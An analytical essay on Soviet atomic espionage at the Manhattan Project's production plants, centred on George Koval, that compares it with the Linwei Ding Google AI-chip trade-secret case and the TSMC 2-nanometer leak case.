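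By then Soviet espionage was constantly in the news. Bentley's story became public that summer, and on September 18 the New York Times led with news of a forthcoming report on atomic spying that would expose previously unknown members of a ring based partly in New York. The next evening Koval took his girlfriend, Jean Finkelstein, to an exhibition called "Man and the Atom." It had a scale model of Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant and animated panels on how plutonium was made, so much of what Koval had seen in 1944 was now public entertainment. He told her he expected to meet old colleagues from Oak Ridge. The couple stayed until the doors closed at midnight, but none of them came. Denison University's *Sleeper Agent* (2021), another excerpt from Hagedorn's book, relies on Finkelstein's memories for this scene, including her impression that he was unusually anxious.

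He sailed on October 6 aboard the liner America, bound for Le Havre. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he had obtained a U.S. passport for six months' travel in Europe for a company called Atlas Trading. He had told friends he was thinking of going to Poland or Israel, and one close friend understood that he would be a manager at a power plant construction site in Poland. Finkelstein learned he was gone when she telephoned and his landlady said he had left the day before with only a duffel bag. By November he was in Moscow.

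In 2007 the Russian newspaper Rossiiskaia Gazeta gave a more dramatic version, which *A Spy's Path* repeats, that Koval fled because American counterintelligence had found Soviet literature presenting his family as happy immigrants. Such literature may well have existed, since Paul Novick had praised the Kovals to his New York readers in 1936. But if investigators had connected it with a former soldier from the bomb project, they would hardly have let him leave on an American passport in his own name. It seems more likely that Koval feared they would make the connection.

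### His reception in Moscow

Koval wrote a long report for the GRU, which discharged him in July 1949, the month before the Soviet test. Although he had spent nine years in the armed forces, his papers described him as an untrained rifleman with the rank of private. He earned a doctorate at the Mendeleev Institute in 1952 but could not find a job. He was Jewish and born in America, and he could not tell employers what he had been doing there for eight years. He later wrote to Kramish that nobody wanted to risk hiring him, partly because a man with his record might be an American spy.

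After Stalin died in 1953, Koval asked the GRU for help. Hagedorn takes its reply as proof that it respected him. That respect was limited, since even an order from the minister of education got him only a laboratory assistant's job at Mendeleev. He eventually became a teacher there, and his students sometimes giggled at his American pronunciation of technical terms. According to Kirkus Reviews, he retired after 35 years on a meager pension. He told Kramish that he was not complaining and should perhaps be thankful that he had not ended up in the Gulag.

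### When American authorities learned of him

*A Spy's Path*, the New York Times article of November 12, 2007, gives two dates for when Washington learned of Koval's spying. It states in one passage that Washington has known since he fled the country, and in another that American intelligence agencies have known "at least since the early 1950s," when investigators interviewed his fellow scientists. Leonardson, summarizing Hagedorn, writes that the FBI began looking for Koval in 1954 while investigating another suspect, and only then uncovered his past.

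The evidence for 1954 is better. Hagedorn read thousands of pages of FBI reports, some obtained through Freedom of Information Act requests. Stewart Bloom, Koval's classmate at City College, remembered agents questioning him nearly a decade after the war ended, which fits that date. Kramish placed his own interview in the early 1950s, but he was speaking about half a century later and could easily have been off by a year or two. The newspaper names no source for the claim that Washington knew from the start. If the claim were true, the FBI would have waited several years before asking Koval's friends about him.

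The U.S. embassy may have received an earlier warning about Koval. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's novel *In the First Circle*, set in Moscow in the winter of 1949, opens with a Soviet diplomat telephoning the embassy to warn that a Soviet agent named Koval is about to receive information at a radio parts shop on how the atomic bomb is produced. The Daily Beast's *The Soviet Atomic Spy Who Asked for a U.S. Pension* (2016) traces the scene to a real call. Soviet security sent a recording of it to a prison laboratory where Solzhenitsyn was an inmate, and a friend of his there had to identify the caller. Solzhenitsyn changed the other names but kept Koval's, apparently because he assumed it was false.

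If the real caller gave that name, an American official heard it about five years before the FBI's search. But Koval had been back in Moscow since November 1948, so he was not going to collect anything in an American shop. The caller may have had old information or meant someone else, or Solzhenitsyn may have altered the details. There is no sign that the embassy's information reached the FBI. When a former student asked Koval about the novel in 2000, he grinned and said only, "How did he learn all that?"

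### What the FBI found and why it stayed secret

The FBI's file on Koval has six volumes and more than a thousand pages, mostly interviews with friends, relatives and colleagues whose names censors have blacked out. Those interviewed described his youthful communism and his popularity with other soldiers and students. Agents looking for him had a postcard from Argentina and a reported sighting in Paris, but Koval was living in Moscow under his own name.

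Leonardson writes that the FBI uncovered "the truth of his past and role," whereas Smithsonian Magazine found no conclusions in the file about what Koval had done or why. Both may be right, since witnesses and old records could show that he had lied to the Army and lived in the Soviet Union, but not what he had told Moscow. To learn that, the FBI needed a confession, a cooperative handler or a decoded cable, and it is not known to have had any of these. The inquiry petered out once agents realized that he was out of reach.

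Kramish said the FBI asked the people it interviewed to keep the matter confidential. Norris, Groves's biographer, thinks disclosure would have been "highly embarrassing" for the government, which is easy to believe, since the Army had given a Soviet officer a top-secret clearance. Secrecy also kept Moscow from learning how much the FBI knew, and with Koval abroad, no trial would make the evidence public. Norris's view is a historian's judgment, and no published official document explains the decision to keep the case secret.

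Koval's spying was kept so secret that the man who had worked with him on his equipment learned of it only from the Nuclear Museum's interviewer. Kramish believed that the FBI had questioned everyone who knew Koval, but its agents either missed this man or did not tell him why they were asking.

### How the story came out

Koval himself set off the disclosure, apparently without meaning to. In 1999, widowed and short of money, he went to the U.S. embassy in Moscow to ask about benefits for his three years in the American army. The Social Security Administration refused in a one-sentence reply in February 2000. Leonardson thinks the GRU feared the publicity if one of its wartime officers asked the Americans for money, so it increased his pension, gave him awards and wrote an official history of his case. Koval, however, told Kramish that he received his medal when Vladimir Lota began researching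 in the archives. The GRU honored him at a closed ceremony in 2000, and that year he told some former students that he had been a spy.

Kramish, an American who already knew Koval's name, tracked him down at about the same time. He had come across references to Koval and the Mendeleev Institute by chance in the U.S. National Archives before any Russian book about Koval appeared.

Lota's 2002 book told the story of "Delmar" without giving his real name, but it included enough biography for Western scholars to learn that he was born in the United States. Someone with the FBI's file on Koval could probably have identified him as "Delmar", but most historians did not know the file existed. Rossiiskaia Gazeta reported that some people in Moscow knew about Koval's past and would quietly point him out at the soccer stadium.

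Koval died on January 31, 2006. Putin may have learned of him only later that year, when he noticed Koval's portrait at the opening of a GRU museum and asked who the man was. Lota returned to the case in a newspaper article in July 2007. It is uncertain whether he named Koval there, but Western accounts treat the award of November 2 as the first public identification of Delmar as Koval. The Associated Press wrote that few people outside the espionage world had known of Koval before then.

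### What the delays meant for judging the damage

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the FBI discovered him | February 1946, his last known report | 1954 | About 8 years |
| Before the public learned his name | 1954 | November 2007 | About 53 years |
| Before outsiders could read his reports | November 2007 | Still waiting | 19 years so far |

The FBI discovered Koval so late that American officials had to interpret the Soviet test of 1949 without knowing about him. They learned of Fuchs within months of the test and could question him, and his confession remains one of the main sources on what he gave away. The FBI could also have questioned Koval during the 32 months he lived in the Bronx after leaving the Army, but it did not suspect him. By 1954 it could only reconstruct what he might have seen. It was also too late to limit the harm, because the Soviet Union had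 its own bombs and an output figure from December 1945 no longer described the American polonium supply.

The FBI's silence mainly affected people outside the government. From 1954, officials with access to the file could learn that a Soviet officer had penetrated Dayton and Oak Ridge, though it is not publicly known whether anyone formally assessed the damage. Historians continued to write about atomic espionage without knowing about Koval, and they lost the chance to question most of the people who had worked with him. Kramish and Bloom were in their eighties by the time reporters asked them about 1944.

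Since 2007, outsiders have been able to check much more of the American account than of the Russian one. Within about two years of the award, journalists were using the FBI file, which confirms Koval's clearance and helps to trace his movements. The GRU still holds his own reports, so anyone judging the damage must rely on the agency's claims about how much he sent.

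## Other Soviet sources on the production plants

Koval ended up at Oak Ridge by luck, so his posting cannot show whether Soviet intelligence wanted people in the bomb plants or just used whatever access it got. The NKVD's files are a better guide than the GRU's because outsiders know much more of what is in them. In *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*, the journalist and former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev quoted and summarized the NKVD's wartime file on the bomb project, which the agency code-named "Enormous." He made these notes between 1993 and 1996 and chose what to copy. American codebreakers had read some of the same cables, so his notes can be partly checked. According to the Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev’s Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014), the notebooks and the decoded cables give the same real names for nearly two hundred cover names. Some passages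 in the notebooks are the full text of cables that the codebreakers had only partly solved.

### What Moscow wanted from the factories

Moscow was asking about factories before Oak Ridge existed. In March 1942 Clarence Hiskey, the Columbia chemist whom the GRU had recruited, told Zalmond Franklin, an old college friend and NKVD courier, that he was working on a radioactive bomb. Moscow responded on April 5 by sending its New York station seven questions, which Vassiliev later copied. The first was about separating uranium-235, including factory methods and industrial equipment. Two others were about how to protect people from radioactivity during production and how laboratory work was being applied in factories. The other four were about progress on the bomb, its shell, its detonator and the German project.

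By February 1944 the NKVD had a plan for Oak Ridge. A report to Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, proposed using an American Communist official to plant agents in and around Knoxville. They were to follow the construction of the plant and later find out how its process worked. The list of places to cover included Nashville, Chattanooga and Asheville, where the NKVD expected the engineers and workers to live. This suggests that Moscow knew little about the site, since Nashville is about 180 miles from Knoxville by road and the Army had built a town for the workers on the reservation. The report also proposed similar measures around Los Alamos, so the NKVD was targeting the laboratory as well as the factories.

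There is no sign that the Knoxville scheme produced any agents. Separately, one man, "Bir," a source since 1935, got a job at the Oak Ridge plant on the NKVD's instructions and moved there at the end of December 1944. In August 1945 the NKVD admitted that it had repeatedly tried and failed to contact him.

### Russell McNutt and the designers of K-25

The NKVD had more success in New York, where Kellex designed K-25. Russell McNutt was a civil engineer from Kansas whose father had founded the state's Communist Labor Party. According to the Nuclear Museum, McNutt was secretly a Communist too and had become friends with Julius Rosenberg when both studied engineering in New York. He joined Kellex in November 1943 at Rosenberg's suggestion, and Rosenberg put him in touch with the NKVD in February 1944.

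This looks like deliberate placement, but no known cable shows Moscow ordering it. Rosenberg may have known only that Kellex did secret war work. Moscow knew the firm mattered by January 1944, when it told its New York station that Fuchs would probably be working there.

The NKVD's New York station reported on February 25, 1944, that McNutt had handed over an assembly blueprint for one section of the plant. According to Vassiliev's notes, the NKVD wrote that February, and again in November, that it was using him without his knowledge. He may have believed his material went no further than Rosenberg or the American Communist Party. He can hardly have believed this after March 11, 1945, when he began meeting a Soviet officer, Anatoly Yatskov, about every two weeks.

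McNutt's information was uneven. He delivered nothing in August 1944, and in September the New York station passed on his news that construction was slow because people expected major design changes. The station called K-25 an "experimental plant," although it was the most expensive plant in the Manhattan Project. Either McNutt or the officers who reported his words did not understand the scale of the plant he was helping to design.

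McNutt's handlers wanted him at Oak Ridge, and early in 1945 Kellex offered him a job there. He turned it down. He told Rosenberg that he did not know what the work would be, that he liked his New York apartment and that the site had no housing for families. He had also put $20,000 into a summer hotel, which he managed himself. The new job paid $80 a week, only $5 more than he was earning, with no chance of making money on the side.

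The NKVD in Moscow tried to change McNutt's mind. On February 9 it told New York to appeal to his sense of civic duty and promise him extra payments, and suggested that a relative could run the hotel. It said it had no agents at Oak Ridge, presumably discounting "Bir" because it could not reach him. Koval had by then been there for six months, but he was a trained officer of the GRU, a separate Soviet service.

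By May, McNutt was giving his wife's illness as the reason for staying, and Kellex had stopped offering him the job. He could not ask for it himself, because people generally went to Oak Ridge only when they had no alternative, and volunteering would have looked odd.

McNutt spent March and April on routine calculations for water supply and ventilation. On May 8 he handed over a plan of the equipment layout in building K-302, part of the plant, with four pages of blueprints. Such drawings would help an engineer lay out a similar building, but they would not show how to make the plant's barriers. The Nuclear Museum notes that McNutt's position gave him no direct access to Oak Ridge's scientific data.

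The NKVD lost touch with McNutt after Elizabeth Bentley's defection in late 1945. The FBI investigated him after Rosenberg's arrest in 1950 because the two had been friends, but Klehr told Pruitt, a writer for the History Channel's website, that it never suspected him of spying. McNutt, who had calculated ventilation, later had a successful career with Gulf Oil and died in 2008, a year before historians named him. According to History News Network's *John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr Say Rosenberg May Have Enlisted Two Spies*, some investigators had guessed that the source behind his cover names was Oppenheimer or the physicist Philip Morrison.

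### Hiskey, Adams and the GRU's interest in production

Hiskey, who worked in the Columbia laboratory that studied gaseous diffusion, was a GRU source on uranium separation more than two years before Koval reached Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes (2023), in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, write that he cooperated from 1941 with Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living illegally in the United States. In October 1943 Hiskey moved to the Chicago laboratory that worked on plutonium, so he had seen research on both bomb materials.

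In a letter that reached Moscow in June 1944, Adams described a bomb using uranium and plutonium and mentioned three production methods, though he wrote that the plants were in New Mexico and Mississippi. He also sent about a thousand pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the head of the GRU passed another 3,869 pages from Adams to Pervukhin, the official overseeing the Soviet project. Most of their contents are unknown. The GRU's documents on the Chicago and Oak Ridge reactors, which arrived that summer, may have come from the same source.

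Army counterintelligence received a tip in 1944 that Hiskey was a Communist. Its agents watched him and saw him meet a man later identified as Adams. When investigators secretly entered Adams's hotel room, they found notes suggesting that he knew about the Manhattan Project. The Army did not want a trial that would reveal the bomb, so it called Hiskey, who held a reserve commission, to active duty and sent him to a base in northern Canada. On the way, an investigator searched his luggage and found seven pages of top-secret notes outlining the project. Hiskey had meanwhile flown to Cleveland to arrange for another project chemist, John Chapin, to meet Adams. Chapin later admitted that the two men had asked him to spy but said he had refused.

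In October 1944 FBI agents searched Adams's room and found notes that mentioned K-25. By then Hiskey had been gone for months. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) suggests that the notes could have come from Koval or from another soldier at Oak Ridge, Oscar Seborer. If they came from Koval, they would be the only known trace of his reporting that American investigators found. But Koval had been at Oak Ridge for only about two months, and Hiskey could have told Adams about K-25 before he left, since the plant used the process his Columbia laboratory had studied.

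The Hiskey case also affects how far Vladimir Lota's account of Koval can be trusted. Klehr and Haynes identify Lota as a retired GRU colonel writing under a pen name. He credited Adams's material to an American scientist, Martin "Kemp," who supposedly fell gravely ill in September 1944. A Soviet message of October 1948 describes "Kemp" as a source whose identity had been completely revealed, and only Hiskey fits that description. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Lota mixed accurate information with disinformation. Lota had a reason to disguise Hiskey, who lived until 1998 and never confessed, but less reason to disguise Koval, who had told former students about his spying by 2000. Still, the precise details in Lota's account are not by themselves evidence that it is true.

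### Spies in the Special Engineer Detachment

At least three known spies were soldiers in the SED, the unit that brought Koval to the project. Seborer joined the Army in October 1942 while studying electrical engineering at Ohio State. The SED sent him to Oak Ridge, where he worked from 1943, and then to Los Alamos. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, dates his first day there to December 21, 1944, and places him in a group that developed the firing circuit for the implosion bomb's detonators. David Greenglass, Rosenberg's brother-in-law, was an SED machinist in the same division at Los Alamos.

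Theodore Hall was probably a fourth. He came to Los Alamos as a civilian physicist and offered his secrets to the Soviets in October 1944. The Army called him up that winter and left him in the same job, as the SED was created to do. He already had his access before the call-up, and if anything the call-up made him less useful as a spy, because he now needed special permission to leave the site.

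The District was authorized to have about 6,000 enlisted men, or one known spy for every 1,500 to 2,000 soldiers. That number equaled only about 1 percent of everyone who worked on the project, yet the SED supplied about half of the known spies. This does not show that the Army vetted its soldiers worse than contractors vetted civilians, because the Army picked SED soldiers for technical jobs, while most people on the project were building workers, clerks and others with little to steal. A fair comparison would need the number of civilians in similar jobs, and it would still rest on a handful of cases and leave out any spies who were never caught.

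Civilian vetting also had failures. Hiskey got his job at Columbia even though former professors had told Army investigators that he was "an out-and-out Red."

The count is also not evidence that Soviet intelligence used the SED to place agents in the project. Koval is the only one of the four known to have been working for Moscow before he joined the project. Greenglass was already at Los Alamos when Rosenberg sent Greenglass's wife, Ruth, to recruit him late in 1944. It is not clear when Seborer began spying. According to Klehr and Haynes, the NKVD dated his group, which included two of his brothers, to 1945, but he may have worked for the GRU earlier.

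The Army assigned soldiers to the project without requiring them to apply. In 1942 Hiskey offered to get Franklin, the NKVD courier, a job on the project, then remembered that university records listed Franklin as a Communist organizer and that the FBI checked applicants. The next year Moscow decided against sending Franklin to Hiskey's laboratory in Chicago because he might fail the check. Vetting kept out at least one known agent, but it did much less to stop a soldier whom the Army had chosen for his training and whose politics or past were not on file.

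### What plant sources and Los Alamos sources delivered

The NKVD got far more from Los Alamos than from its sources on the plants. McNutt is known to have delivered only a few drawings, and "Bir" delivered nothing. At Los Alamos, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass each reported on the first plutonium bomb before its test, and Vassiliev's notes record that their accounts mostly agreed. Greenglass also supplied a 22-page description of the atomic bomb and sketches of the laboratory's buildings. Seborer's contribution is unknown.

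Much of what Moscow learned about production came from people who did not work in the plants. While Fuchs was in New York, from late 1943 to August 1944, he advised Kellex on K-25. Carr quotes him as saying that he developed the theory of the plant's control system, a far more technical subject than the water pipes McNutt worked on. At a single meeting in March 1944, Fuchs gave his courier 50 pages. Greenglass also passed on something about Y-12's electromagnetic method, in a set of papers that the NKVD rated highly valuable. The papers are undated, and he was still delivering material in September 1945, so they may date from after the Smyth Report publicly described the method.

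London was also a better source than New York for most of the war. The United States shared reports with British scientists, and an NKVD source code-named "Eric," who worked in a Cambridge laboratory, passed them on. In March 1944 he supplied an American reactor design that he said contained everything needed to build a plant. That August a colleague lent him the key to a library of secret reports, and the NKVD made him a copy. In November the NKVD admitted that most of its information on the American project came from its London station.

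Moscow could thus learn how a plant was meant to work by using reports and the theorists who advised its designers. These sources were less likely to reveal what a plant produced each month or which process its operators had given up. Vassiliev's notes record no NKVD delivery similar to the Dayton polonium figures that Lota attributes to Koval.

The Soviet project was slow to use the intelligence it received. According to a plan from the fall of 1945, Kurchatov's laboratory held up to 3,000 pages of the NKVD's atomic intelligence that had "barely been used to this day." The NKVD had an interest in blaming the scientists, who had clearly read some of the material. But the backlog is another reason not to assume that a report helped the Soviet bomb project just because it reached Moscow.

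### How far "targeting" is justified

Whether Soviet intelligence targeted the plants depends partly on how its sources came to be where they were.

| Source | Service | Workplace | Did Soviet intelligence steer him there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNutt | NKVD | Kellex, New York | Apparently, through Rosenberg; he refused Oak Ridge |
| "Bir" | NKVD | Oak Ridge | Yes, but it could not contact him |
| Hiskey | GRU | Columbia, Chicago | No evidence |
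| Koval | GRU | Oak Ridge, Dayton | No evidence |
| Seborer | NKVD, perhaps GRU earlier | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | No evidence |
| Fuchs | GRU, then NKVD | New York, Los Alamos | No, he came with British scientists |
| Hall | NKVD | Los Alamos | No, he volunteered once there |
| Greenglass | NKVD | Los Alamos | No, it recruited him there |

The two men whom Soviet intelligence seems to have steered into their jobs both worked on uranium production. The NKVD also tried to get people into laboratories. From late 1943 it wanted to plant a physicist with Hiskey in Chicago, but it never managed to. The NKVD does seem to have targeted Oak Ridge, since it named the site, made a plan, sent one man and pressed another to go, but it had little success there. Its best sources on the bomb's design mostly came through volunteers, relatives or the GRU.

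In October 1944, Hall mentioned the center in Washington State, meaning Hanford. A year later the NKVD was only beginning to plan work against Hanford, and it admitted that it had done nothing on the bomb in the western United States since the start of 1944 because it had no officers there. No known Soviet source worked at Hanford, although the site made the plutonium for the bomb that the Soviet Union copied. There is also no sign that either the NKVD or Soviet military intelligence was trying to get someone into Dayton before the Army sent Koval there.

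There is less evidence about the GRU. Adams's letter and the notes in his hotel room show that it was collecting information about production before Koval could have supplied much, but not that it preferred factories to laboratories or tried to place anyone in a plant. According to Lota, the GRU had Koval track Oak Ridge's polonium. In that limited sense it targeted the plant's product, but only after the U.S. Army had assigned Koval there.

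## Recent thefts of data-center and chip-production knowledge

Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied files on the chips and software of the company's AI data centers in 2022 and 2023. In 2025 prosecutors in Taiwan charged three engineers over secrets from TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips. Both cases concerned how to build computing power for AI, not how to build an AI model. Prosecutors did not accuse a government of directing the theft in either case, whereas Koval was a serving officer of the GRU.

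### What Ding took

Ding, a Chinese national, started at Google in May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software that runs Google's data centers for AI. Part of his job was to help graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently. Google buys its GPUs from another company and designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). It builds special machines to hold both kinds of chip and writes the software that divides work among thousands of them.

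The indictment sorts the stolen trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs, from the chip's internal specifications to the software that manages large groups of chips. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software, and two cover the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines. No category covers an AI model, so these secrets would not have given a rival any model weights.

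The indictment describes in detail only Ding's work on GPU software, but five of the seven categories concern TPUs or the network card. His job authorized him to see information about the data centers' hardware, their software and the models they ran. Like Koval's job in health physics, Ding's took him well beyond a single specialty.

Published counts of what he took vary because they measure different things. The first charges mentioned more than 500 files, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and the 2025 indictment mentioned more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the prosecution's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. At trial the government called 105 of these documents trade secrets.

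### How the copying escaped notice

Google logged its employees' file transfers and had a system for catching data that left its network. Ding copied text from internal files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors say this helped him avoid immediate detection. They do not explain how, but a new PDF made from notes probably looked less suspicious than one of Google's own files.

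His uploads began on May 21, 2022, and continued until May 2, 2023. He spent almost five months of that period in China. The uploads left traces in the history of his network activity, but for more than a year and a half Google did not know there was anything to look for. It found the traces once it searched that history.

A central dispute at the trial was how closely Google guarded the documents. The indictment states that only employees whose duties related to the subject could see such material. But Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, and that the company's system of confidentiality labels made no sense, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that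 they also said some documents had no confidentiality notice and Google's patents had already disclosed some of the information.

This mattered because information legally counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. The jury rejected the defense's argument after deliberating for three hours. It could still have accepted the defense's count of people with access, because guards, logins and logs may be reasonable measures even when many people can read the documents. If that count was right, more people could read many of these documents than worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

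### What gave him away

On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed within days. On December 8 he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted any non-public information he had from his job, but he did not mention the earlier uploads.

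Google seems to have accepted this at first, since it left Ding's network access in place for another three weeks. Within 18 days of signing the statement, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned.

Google learned around December 29 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It then cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his past activity. Its investigators also found camera footage of another employee scanning his badge at the entrance to his building on three days when he was in China. According to Bloomberg Government's report on the verdict, the employee was one of his former interns. FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

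| What Ding did | Date | When Google learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First upload | May 21, 2022 | About December 29, 2023 | 19 months |
| Last upload to the first account | May 2, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 | 8 months |
| Pitch to investors in Beijing | November 24, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 | 5 weeks |
| Upload to the second account | December 2, 2023 | By December 8, 2023 | Under a week |
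| First badge scan by a colleague | December 4, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 | Under 4 weeks |

The quick detection in December shows that Google's monitoring could work, but Google did not find the earlier and much larger theft until Ding's public pitch gave it a reason to look further back. If he had stopped uploading in May 2023 and kept quiet about his company, he might well have left with everything he had taken.

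### The companies in China

In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese company that planned to make software to speed up AI work on GPUs. According to the emails, Rongshu had offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. He joined its meetings with investors that winter. The timing suggests that he started copying before he had the offer, though he and Rongshu could have been talking for some time.

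By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that assigns tasks to the chips in a data center. MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that invests in startups, agreed to provide capital for 7 percent of the company. Ding told investors that he was one of only ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology. A company document he circulated referred to experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

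Prosecutors told the jury that the copying followed his business plans, and that he uploaded more of Google's documents when potential investors asked for technical details. He did not tell Google about either company.

### Profit or the Chinese state

Ding faced seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. Before the trial, his lawyers argued that the charge could not apply because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed because the law has no such requirement. A conviction for economic espionage would therefore not show that China had ordered the theft.

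The evidence of a link to the state dates mainly from late 2023. In November Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies on AI. In December he applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, writing that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international level. According to the Justice Department, China uses such programs to offer salaries, research funds and other rewards to people who bring back knowledge from abroad. A Zhisuan memo, also from December, proposed selling to government agencies and universities. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that, according to evidence at trial, Ding intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

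The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026. At a hearing in June, Judge Chhabria was skeptical of the espionage convictions. He pointed out that the government had based the theft on the uploads, which ended in the spring of 2023, and the intent to help China on events that came months later. A prosecutor replied that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state as early as May 2022. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

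The December 2023 download might have solved the prosecutors' problem, because by then there was plenty of evidence that Ding was looking for help from the state. But the judge thought the prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. They answered that the uploads and the download were parts of one continuing crime.

On August 20 Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The acquittal depends heavily on timing and on how the government argued its case. It leaves open whether Ding wanted Chinese state customers by the end of 2023, though the company memo suggests he did.

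The profit motive is much better established. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that when the judge refused to overturn the theft convictions in June, he wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. When agents arrested Ding in March 2024, the US Department of Justice had quoted a U.S. attorney who said Ding had been secretly working to enrich himself and two companies in China.

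Still, the Chinese government could have benefited without directing him. Talent programs and the prospect of state customers give people a reason to bring valuable knowledge, and officials do not have to ask where it came from. No published evidence shows that anyone in the government knew about the files.

### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000. The theft counts alone had carried up to ten years each.

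The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October.

That month the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which authorizes sanctions on foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The department said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in such a theft or benefited from it. The sanctions were an executive decision, and no court has tried the company. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and said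 the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

### What the Google files would let a rival do

Prosecutors said expert witnesses had testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Google had spent more than ten years developing its own. The defense replied that Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. Both statements could be true. Experts estimated the documents' value by reading them, because nobody has shown that Zhisuan built anything with them.

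A rival could probably have used the documents on connecting and managing GPUs sooner than the TPU specifications, because it could apply some of the same methods to chips it already owned. Someone with the TPU specifications would know a great deal about how Google's chip works but would still need a factory able to make it, and few companies have one. U.S. restrictions limit China's access to the most advanced GPUs, which makes it more important for Chinese companies to get good results from large numbers of weaker ones.

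A rival would also have needed engineers who could understand and adapt the designs. Ding knew the GPU software from his work and would have kept that knowledge when he left. The prosecution argued that he wanted more than his own knowledge and experience could get him. Thousands of pages on chips and networking would have given a new company details it could otherwise have obtained only by hiring several more specialists from Google or redoing the work.

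### The TSMC case

TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design, including most of the leading AI processors. Its newest process in 2025 was called 2-nanometer, a name that refers to a generation of technology rather than the size of any part of the chip. In August 2025 the company said that routine monitoring had revealed unauthorized activity and a possible leak of trade secrets. Taiwanese prosecutors had already detained several people.

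On August 27 the prosecutors charged three engineers, Chen Li-ming, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping. Chen had left TSMC to work for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-production machines. The prosecutors alleged that from 2023 to 2025 he got confidential information from Wu and Ko, who were still at TSMC. They said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines, which remove material from a silicon wafer in precise patterns, so that TSMC would choose them for 2-nanometer production.

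The charges included offenses under Taiwan's National Security Act, which gives special protection to technologies the government considers critical. The prosecutors asked for prison terms of 14 years for Chen, nine for Wu and seven for Ko. In December 2025 they also charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, saying it had not done enough to prevent the theft, and asked for a fine of 120 million Taiwan dollars, a little under $4 million. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed the employee involved and that its own inquiry had found no evidence that the information had reached third parties.

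The alleged motive was commercial but unusual, because the secrets were supposed to help a supplier sell machines to the company that had lost them. It is less clear whether Chen expected a personal reward beyond success in his job. The National Security Act also covers thefts for private purposes when the technology is important enough, so its use here does not imply that a foreign state was involved.

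The same information could have harmed TSMC more in the hands of another chipmaker. Details of how TSMC etches its newest chips could save a competitor some trial and error, but they would not let it copy the whole process, which has hundreds of other steps that must all work reliably on the same wafer. An equipment maker can use information about a single step more easily, because its machine performs only that step.

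The TSMC material is closer than Ding's files to what Koval could see at Dayton, because it concerned how a factory makes its product. Ding's TPU documents describe a chip that somebody else would have to manufacture. A country that wanted to produce its own AI chips would benefit far more from having both kinds of information than from having either alone.

### What public cases can show about AI data centers

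Ding, a software engineer, took plans for data centers through Google's network. A technician, guard or contractor inside a data center would have different opportunities to spy. Court records are a poor guide to how often such people do so, and even a complete absence of public cases would be weak evidence that none had.

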